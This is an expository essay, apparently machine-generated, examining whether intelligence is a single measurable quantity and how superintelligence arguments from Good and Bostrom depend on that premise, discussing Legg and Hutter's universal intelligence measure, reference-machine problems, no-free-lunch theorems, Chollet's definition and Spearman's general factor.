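# Whether intelligence is a single measurable quantity, and the premises of superintelligence arguments

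## What do arguments for superintelligence assume about intelligence and minds?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that machines could reach this level, perhaps soon after they reach the human one. Others have made similar arguments since the 1960s. The argument relies on some beliefs about minds that its supporters seldom defend: that all minds fit on one scale from less to more intelligent, that thinking can run on hardware other than a brain, and that people will be able to copy a mind much as they copy a file.

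### Some basic terms

Most discussion of AI today concerns language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Researchers compare these programs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score for each system. Scores on two benchmarks correlate if the systems that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A correlation doesn't show why the scores move together. Schoolchildren's scores on two tests, for example, could correlate highly because both tests draw on a shared ability, or because some of the children attend a good school that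 raises their scores on both.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though authors set different standards for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that describes AI at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks". Experts in the surveys that Bostrom reports instead answered questions about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A system might well meet one of these standards but not the other.

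Ranking things is easier than measuring them. A steward who records only the order in which runners finish a race has ranked them. With a stopwatch, the steward can also record that the winner finished ten seconds ahead of the second runner, who was only a tenth of a second ahead of the third. Quantities such as time and temperature are called scalars because a single number can express them. If one pupil is better at French and another at algebra, nobody can even rank them overall without deciding how much each subject counts.

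### Good's argument

In its usual form the argument goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His reasoning takes up a single paragraph and has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
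2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

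It almost follows logically from the definition that the machine could design better machines, because a machine that outdoes everyone at everything intellectual also outdoes engineers at engineering. An intelligence explosion requires the further assumption that each gain in design skill is large enough to produce the next. Without it, a machine that designs better than any human could still produce a better machine than any human could have designed, but a long run of improvements might not follow. Good offers no separate argument for this assumption. He does address a different worry, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replies that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

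Good also needed a reason to expect an ultraintelligent machine, since defining one does not show that it will be built. His reason was based on cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

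In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thinks engineers could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton and beyond for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. These relative costs imply a scale of intelligence on which the lizard is far below the baby and the ordinary baby is only just below Newton.

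Good's dates for the ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. These errors suggest that he underestimated the difficulty, but they barely weaken the five steps, which contain no dates.

### Bostrom's picture of progress

Half a century later, Bostrom quoted Good's paragraph and compared progress in AI to a train journey. Human-level intelligence is one stop on the line, and superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance further on. He says the train is likely to "swoosh right by" the human-level stop, which he calls Humanville Station.

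The book also graphs machine capability over time. In the passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom puts the most advanced AI of 2014 far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". The curve then rises to rough parity with that baseline, later to parity with the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally to "strong superintelligence", a vastly higher level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, also describes what Bostrom calls the crossover, a point soon after the human level beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom considers whether the climb from the human level to superintelligence would take decades or centuries, months or years, or minutes to days, and he thinks the slowest is the least likely.

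A formula governs how steep the curve is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Together they determine the rate of the intelligence explosion that Good described. Past the crossover, the system supplies much of the effort itself, so optimization power grows as intelligence grows. If recalcitrance does not grow to match, intelligence rises sharply.

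Describing how fast intelligence grows requires a scale for measuring it, which Good's definition did not need. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* illustrated the difficulty with two computers, one more powerful than the other. The more powerful one may count as twice as smart because it can compute twice as many square roots in the same time, or as smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. The same series of machines can therefore show explosive or steady growth, depending on which measure one picks.

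### Where the premises come in

Arguments for superintelligence rely on four premises about minds. The table states each one precisely and shows where the arguments use it.

| Premise | What it claims | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| An ordering of minds | Of any two minds, human or artificial, one is more intelligent or they are level | The phrases "human level" and "above human level"; the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph |
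| Room above the human level | Minds far more capable than the cleverest person are possible | Good's definition; the part of the curve beyond parity |
| Cognition on other hardware | Something other than a living brain can do the same cognitive work | Before Good's first step, as a reason to expect such a machine at all |
| Copying or uploading | People can duplicate a mind that runs as software, and perhaps scan a human mind into software | The speed of the climb, through the number of minds at work on it |

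The premise that authors most often leave unstated is that minds can be ordered by intelligence. Good moves from a lizard to a baby to Newton without mentioning that he has used a scale. Bostrom explains general intelligence only in passing, as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. His phrase "any reasonable metric" was harmless in 2014, when AI systems fell so far short of people on so many tasks that every sensible way of combining the tasks into one score gave the same result. The phrase becomes more of a problem as AI performance nears parity with people, because the result can then depend on how the tasks are combined.

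Some philosophers state the premise explicitly. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, says his version of the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical paper, lists naming a quantity as the first component of any singularity hypothesis, before the claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating pace. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the underlying assumption the linear model of intelligence. They point out that claims of exponential growth need this assumption, because if levels of intelligence can't be ordered, there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis.

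Superintelligence can be defined without a single scale of intelligence. Good's definition goes activity by activity and Bostrom's goes domain by domain, and neither mentions a total. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) grades a machine separately in each class of problems, from subhuman up to optimal. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for a machine that, in every cognitive domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal. He includes "optimal" because some domains have a ceiling. No mind can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example. The single scale comes in with the graph and with the notion of a human level, which the machine is supposed to pass on its way up.

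Arguments for superintelligence assume that intelligence can exceed the human level, and Good and Bostrom both defend this premise explicitly. Good asked in 1962 whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that there was none. In a note, he considers whether people are not much cleverer than they are because brains beyond a certain size become impossible to organise. He prefers the explanation that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that doesn't apply to machines. Bostrom, in passages from his book collected on the website organism.earth, suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, and that they filled the niche because they got there first. He also holds that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds", a point Good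 also made with his price list. These remarks support the view that evolution need not have produced the best possible mind, but they don't show how far above the human level intelligence could go.

Arguments for superintelligence leave the choice of hardware only partly open. Bostrom says that his earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), doesn't specify the material: it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He also leaves consciousness undecided. But the forecast in the same paper assumes that a computer can do the brain's work, because it converts that work into a number of computer operations. Bostrom takes about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second along each synapse and 5 bits per signal, and arrives at roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A second method scales up from the retina,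 whose work engineers know how to imitate, and gives 10<sup>14</sup>. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but both assume that signals between neurons are the part of the brain's activity that matters for intelligence. Bostrom acknowledges part of this assumption when he says that he simply assumes quantum effects play no functional role. Good had made a similar calculation in dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron and a hundred billion for a whole man.

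Good's five steps do not include copying. The closest he comes is suggesting, in the 1962 essay, that machines could exchange information quickly enough to act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on slow speech. The premise appears later, when authors discuss speed. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, wrote in 1985 about a rapidly increasing population of artificial AI researchers, which is possible only if making another member takes few resources. In Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a project grows by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a more demanding version because someone would have to scan a particular human brain and then run it on a computer. This literature treats it mostly as one possible route to human-level AI.

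### Kelly's list

The best-known attempt to state the premises explicitly came from an opponent, the technology writer Kevin Kelly. His 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium, lists five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will soon take over. Kelly says that no evidence supports them and offers five opposing "heresies" that he thinks have more evidence.

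| | The assumption, according to Kelly | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| 2 | People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either |
| 3 | People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media |
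| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The counter-claims do not quite contradict the assumptions they are paired with. In the first row, the assumption is about the pace of AI progress and the counter-claim is about the dimensions of intelligence, so someone could accept both by holding that AI is improving exponentially at many separate things. In the third row, Kelly concedes that other media could in principle emulate human thought, but objects that cost would be a constraint.

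The list also doesn't match the four premises above. It includes hardware and ordering, which the first counter-claim disputes. It also includes room above the human level, but as an infinite scale, which is much more than the argument requires. Good and Bostrom need only that minds well beyond the human level are possible. The fifth row concerns what a superintelligence could achieve, which depends on the world as much as on minds. The list omits copying, although Kelly's catalogue of conceivable minds, later in the essay, includes one that can clone itself exactly many times.

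### Three questions that often run together

Kelly's first counter-claim is that intelligence is not one thing, so nobody can be smarter than humans. But whether intelligence is one thing, whether anyone can measure it, and whether anyone can be smarter than humans are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

A single number can usefully measure several distinct abilities. A decathlon score combines results from ten events using an agreed table, but nobody concludes that pole vaulting and running 1,500 metres are one ability. A single quantity can also exist before anyone has a way to measure it, as temperature did when people could tell a hotter bath from a cooler one but had no thermometers. A machine that beat every person at every intellectual task would score higher than any of them however the tasks were weighted, even if intelligence were a loose bundle of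 unrelated skills and psychologists had given up trying to measure it.

Supporters of the argument can go wrong here just as easily. Even if intelligence were one quantity and could be measured perfectly, machines might still be unable to have much more of it than people do. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum.

A commentary on a talk by Chalmers, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that intelligence is hard to analyze and even harder to measure, and that without a quantitative measure nobody could tell human-level AI from greater-than-human AI, or from AI far above that. This is too strict for the first distinction, since a ranking would be enough to show that a machine had passed the most intelligent human. The objection has more force for AI far above that level. Chalmers suggests that superintelligence should be at least as far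 beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Checking whether a machine qualifies would mean comparing the sizes of two gaps in intelligence, which a ranking alone does not allow.

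## Could one number rank every possible mind?

Ranking minds requires less than measuring the gaps between them, but even a ranking can depend on choices that facts about the minds don't settle. Suppose three AI systems attempt the same three tasks, each marked out of ten.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.67 | 6.50 |
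| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8.33 | 8.75 |

A scores four points higher than B on the first task, five points lower on the second and the same on the third. A therefore ranks above B whenever the first task's weight is more than 1.25 times the second's. B ranks higher with equal weights, but A ranks higher if the first task counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each. Neither weighting is a mistake, because choosing between them depends on a judgement about which tasks matter more, and that judgement can't be derived from the marks.

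C is easier to rank because it beats A and B on every task and therefore finishes first under any positive weights. One system dominates another when it is at least as good at every task and better at some. We can identify dominance from the order of finish on each task, without a total score. Good's ultraintelligent machine would dominate people in this sense.

Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, one of two systems would beat the other on every task a quarter of the time with three tasks, but only about once in 500 times with ten. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which makes dominance more common, but in many pairs of minds each still does better on some tasks, as with A and B. Ranking every possible mind with one number therefore requires a weight for every possible task and a reason for choosing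 those weights.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

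An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the tosses. If the coins are biased, a different guess may win more often, and a good player will work this out from the results. Legg and Hutter argue that seemingly any game, test or problem fits this framework, with the goal implied by what earns reward.

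An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The letter μ stands for one of them.
- V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
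- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity.

The weights matter most. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. In their measure, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

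The resulting score does not depend on how other agents perform, unlike an IQ, which compares a person with a population. It also gives sensible results in some simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude learning program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one scores higher, because almost every environment contains some regularity it can exploit.

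Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do. A person should spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score about as well. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found a little evidence for this in a 2011 experiment, where people did no better than a simple table-based learning algorithm in small artificial environments.

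AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its surroundings and initially gives each one the probability 2<sup>−K</sup>. It updates these probabilities with each observation, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments. No agent has a higher weighted average, though another may do better in a particular environment.

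This score is the closest thing in the literature to the vertical axis that Bostrom's graph needs, and some researchers use it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its fourteen authors, describes a continuum of intelligence with AGI at roughly the level of a median human, superintelligence far above it and AIXI at the end. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. Their working definition of superintelligence is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which is much closer to dominance than to a total.

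Nobody can compute the score exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. A search can keep lowering its estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but it cannot confirm that it has reached the minimum. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their measure with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

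This is a fair defence. A more serious problem is that the formula defines many rankings, and they disagree.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, a programming language built around lists. If program length is measured in Lisp, environments that lists can describe compactly count as simple and receive large weights. Prolog, a language built around logical rules, favours environments with logical structure. In the formal theory, the language is that of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

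A standard theorem limits how much this choice can change K. Switching from one reference machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. An extra 100 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a million-bit file, but K is an exponent in the intelligence score, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

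In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior", where a prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to environments before it has observed anything. It works as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish. "Do nothing" will serve.
2. Design an environment that behaves just like the usual weighted mixture of all environments for as long as the agent keeps to the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, the rewards drop to zero and stay there forever.
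3. Choose a reference machine that gives this trap a very large weight. Every other computable environment keeps some weight, so the result is still a legitimate version of the measure.
4. Give AIXI these weights and let it act.

While AIXI does nothing, it observes the same things whether or not the trap exists, so its observations never count as evidence against the trap. Suppose the trap starts with 100 times the weight of all the alternatives combined. AIXI then assigns it a probability of 100/101 and calculates that any departure will earn at most 1/101 of the maximum reward. As long as AIXI expects doing nothing to earn more than about 1 per cent of the maximum, it keeps doing nothing and never takes the exploratory step that would reveal its mistake.

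By definition, AIXI has the highest score on its own reference machine. On this machine, it behaves almost exactly like the policy of doing nothing, so that policy also scores very close to the maximum. A reference machine can be constructed in the same way to give any computable policy a near-maximum score.

A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine, because AIXI will copy the policy the prior was built around, even if that policy is terrible. Leike and Hutter also show that an AIXI with ordinary weights can score badly. They measure it on a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while almost any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. For agents with a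 fixed lifespan, they construct a machine on which all policies get the same score, by scrambling the agent's actions so thoroughly that no choice affects its expected reward.

The theorem about translating between machines does little to protect the ranking. With the numbers above, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one, which is very little by the standards of Kolmogorov complexity but enough to overturn the ranking.

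Another theorem in the same paper shows that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two policies that ever behave differently, there is an environment where, from the first situation in which they differ, one receives rewards forever and the other receives none. If "every task" means every computable task, then no system can dominate its rivals as C dominates A and B. Bostrom's definition avoids this result because it covers only domains of interest, and nobody is interested in environments designed only to punish a particular agent. The definition therefore doesn't need weights, but it still depends on a choice of tasks.

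### Natural reference machines

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. It would be odd to reject a measure just because someone could choose a bad reference machine for it. If simple, natural reference machines all give similar rankings, the theorem may not matter much in practice.

Legg and Veness had already tested one such machine in 2011, after Hibbard raised a similar worry about reference machines in 2009. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Short programs turned up more often than long ones, so the sampling automatically applied the weights. Each program served as an environment with rewards between −100 and +100, and Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long. An agent that acted at random scored zero on average.

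The other agents ranged from one that only tracked the average reward of each action, through several versions of a standard learning algorithm, to MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs per test for most of them. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first. Small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, made no real difference.

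This is encouraging but weak evidence. Legg and Veness call it "one data point", though they are somewhat reassured that BF was the first and only machine they tried. Several of the agents were refinements of one another, so the test had few pairs in which each agent had advantages over the other, as A and B do. MC-AIXI, the agent that differed most from the rest, was also the one whose rank changed. It learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, so the ranking depended on how much time the agents had, even on a single reference machine.

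No one has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translation to some accepted machine doesn't solve the problem, because the accepted machine must still be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a condition that any class of suitable machines would have to meet, but it does not identify such a class.

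Some researchers also object to any weighting by simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness found that BF programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and that by about 30 symbols many environments seemed incomprehensible to them. Neither kind looks much like the problems people care about. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine could instead resemble the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how often it arises there. That would make the score more relevant, but someone would first have to build a model of the real world.

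*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) takes a step in that direction by using language models as the reference machines. Each question shows the start of a sequence, such as the first letters of the chemical elements, and asks for the next five terms. A question's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest hint that gets the reference model to continue the sequence correctly. A hint's complexity combines how improbable its words are under the reference model with the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to answer. Because complexity includes running time, difficulty is computable in principle. In practice, another language model searches for simple hints and may miss the simplest.

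Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as the reference machine, 51 questions passed every check. Harder questions had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. He then repeated the test with two other small models as reference machines. The same six systems ranked in the top half all three times, but the order within the halves changed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked above Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite when Qwen3-14B was the reference, and below it with each of the other two. Part of the change may be due to the questions, because a different set passed the checks with each reference model.

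The broad ranking therefore held when the reference machine changed, but closer comparisons did not. This stability has a drawback, because the reference models all learned from human writing. Hernández-Orallo lists a bias towards English and Western culture among the test's limitations, along with its restriction to sequences. A brilliant mind that had never heard of the chemical elements would find some of the questions very hard. His test is a reasonable way to compare language models, but it is far from being able to rank every possible mind.

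### No free lunch

Some researchers try to avoid the choice of weights by treating all problems equally. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every method then performs equally well on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for learning from examples, in which every possible assignment of answers to questions is equally likely. A learner sees the answers to some questions and has to predict the rest. Whatever method it uses and whatever examples it has seen, its expected error on the remaining questions is (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of possible answers to each question. With two possible answers, it is wrong half the time on average, the same as if it guessed at random.

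Suppose that a lamp has lit on each of the first thousand presses of a switch. Of all the possible sequences that begin this way, half continue with the lamp lighting and half with it staying dark. If all sequences are equally likely, the first thousand presses give no evidence about the next one. Equal weights separated A from B in the table because there were only three tasks. Over all possible problems of this kind, equal weights give every learner the same score, including one that learns nothing.

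*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal likelihood "misguided" and absurd in any real situation. Lamps, diseases and languages follow patterns, and a learner that looks for patterns will beat one that doesn't. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that the problems people want to solve share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, suit that structure well.

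This reply succeeds against the claim that no learner can be better than another in the actual world. As the *Treatise* acknowledges, it leaves a philosophical gap. People expect patterns to continue because patterns have continued in the past, and that reasoning is circular. But anyone who plans for tomorrow relies on the same assumption, so the gap isn't a special weakness of measuring intelligence. The theorem still shows that a ranking of learners always depends on an assumption about which problems are likely or important.

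Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost no energy to each, so a definition that covers everything computable sets an impossible goal. This would be a good objection if all tasks had equal weight, but in Legg and Hutter's measure the weights shrink so quickly that a finite list of environments carries 99 per cent of the total. An agent could in principle score well by mastering that list, although the reference machine determines which environments are on it.

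### Is human intelligence general?

The same theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people call their own intelligence general only because they can't see how specialised it is. His example was chess, which humans play badly by a computer's standards because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The quotations come from The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

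Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, and took this to be the practical implication of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he held that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

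Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, published a reply two months later. They wrote that even if brains can in principle compute anything, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other humans.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Someone who needed a warehouse of paper and a million years to match a chess program would be general in Hassabis's sense but very bad at chess in LeCun's. Neither sense produces a ranking. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, so Hassabis's sense doesn't distinguish a laptop from a genius. LeCun's point doesn't rule out superintelligence. If evolution shaped people for a narrow set of tasks, machines may be able to far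 exceed them at others, as chess programs already do at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. A machine that had done so would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without being general in any absolute sense.

### Measuring learning instead of skill

Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet had already based a definition of intelligence on a similar idea. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that high skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it by programming knowledge of a task into a system or training the system on an enormous number of examples. Either way, a high score may reveal little about how the system would cope with something new.

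Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what a system knows at the start, how much experience it receives, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after ten million, a test of skill would give them the same score, but his definition makes the first far more intelligent. ARC Prize, the organisation that promotes his approach, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

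The definition still leaves the problem of weights, because efficiency can vary from task to task just as skill can. One system may learn languages quickly and geometry slowly, and another the reverse. Chollet deals with this by fixing the scope of the tasks. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses puzzles that require only knowledge close to what humans have from birth, and he presents it as a measure of a human-like form of intelligence. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, but it means giving up on ranking every possible mind.

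*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had earlier rejected definitions that count computing resources. They wrote that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does favour agents that learn quickly from experience, so they are closer to Chollet on the use of data than on the use of hardware.

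Measures of skill and of learning can rank the same two minds in opposite orders. A machine might outperform every person at every existing intellectual task because it had trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, yet Chollet's measure could place it below a child who learns a new game in ten minutes. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether that ability comes from quick learning or extensive training. The source of the ability would matter if the next improvement required an idea unlike anything in the training data.

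## Do human and animal test scores reveal one general ability?

Legg and Hutter chose the weights in their measure before testing anyone. Psychologists who study human intelligence usually give many tests to many people first, then derive the weights from how the scores vary together. This works because people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold because the correlations between the tests are all positive.

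### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman built a theory of intelligence on this pattern. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he collected exam results from a boys' preparatory school and adjusted them for age. He also tested how well the boys could tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. These are the correlations he found. "English" covers all the lessons taught in English, including history and geography.

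| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations are all positive, and they almost never rise down a column or across a row. Classics has the highest correlations with everything else, and music has nearly the lowest. Spearman argued that we should expect this pattern if performance in every subject depended on the same general ability, most heavily in classics and least in music.

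Factor analysis turns that idea into arithmetic. It gives each test a loading, which is the test's correlation with the supposed general factor. If the factor is the only thing that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. For classics, English and music, this gives three equations:

- classics × English = 0.78
- classics × music = 0.63
- English × music = 0.51

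Multiplying the classics-English correlation by the classics-music correlation, then dividing by the English-music correlation, gives the square of the classics loading, 0.96. The loadings are therefore about 0.98 for classics, 0.79 for English and 0.64 for music.

So far this proves little, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Adding French provides a test. Its correlation of 0.83 with classics implies a loading of 0.85, which predicts correlations of 0.67 with English and 0.54 with music. Spearman observed 0.67 and 0.57. Maths fits less well, because the same method predicts a correlation of 0.57 with English, but Spearman observed 0.64.

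A computer can find the loadings that best fit the whole table. They are 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for maths, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. For each of the fifteen pairs of tests, the product of the two loadings is within 0.06 of the correlation. Variance measures how much people's scores on a test differ, and the square of a test's loading is the share of that variance the factor accounts for. That share is 92 per cent for classics and 42 per cent for music, and the average over the six tests is 63 per cent. An estimate of each boy's general ability is then a weighted sum of his marks, with the largest weights on the tests with the highest loadings.

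Spearman concluded that all these tests were separate estimates of "the one great common Intellective Function", though he said the claim needed far more evidence to be accepted as a general principle. The correlations with pitch and music came from only 22 boys. He had also found an exception when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. What the Latin pair had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French pair had in common, because tests that closely resemble each other share something beyond the general factor.

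### What later testing found

Psychologists now call Spearman's factor *g*. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence test scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to a single test, and measurement error.

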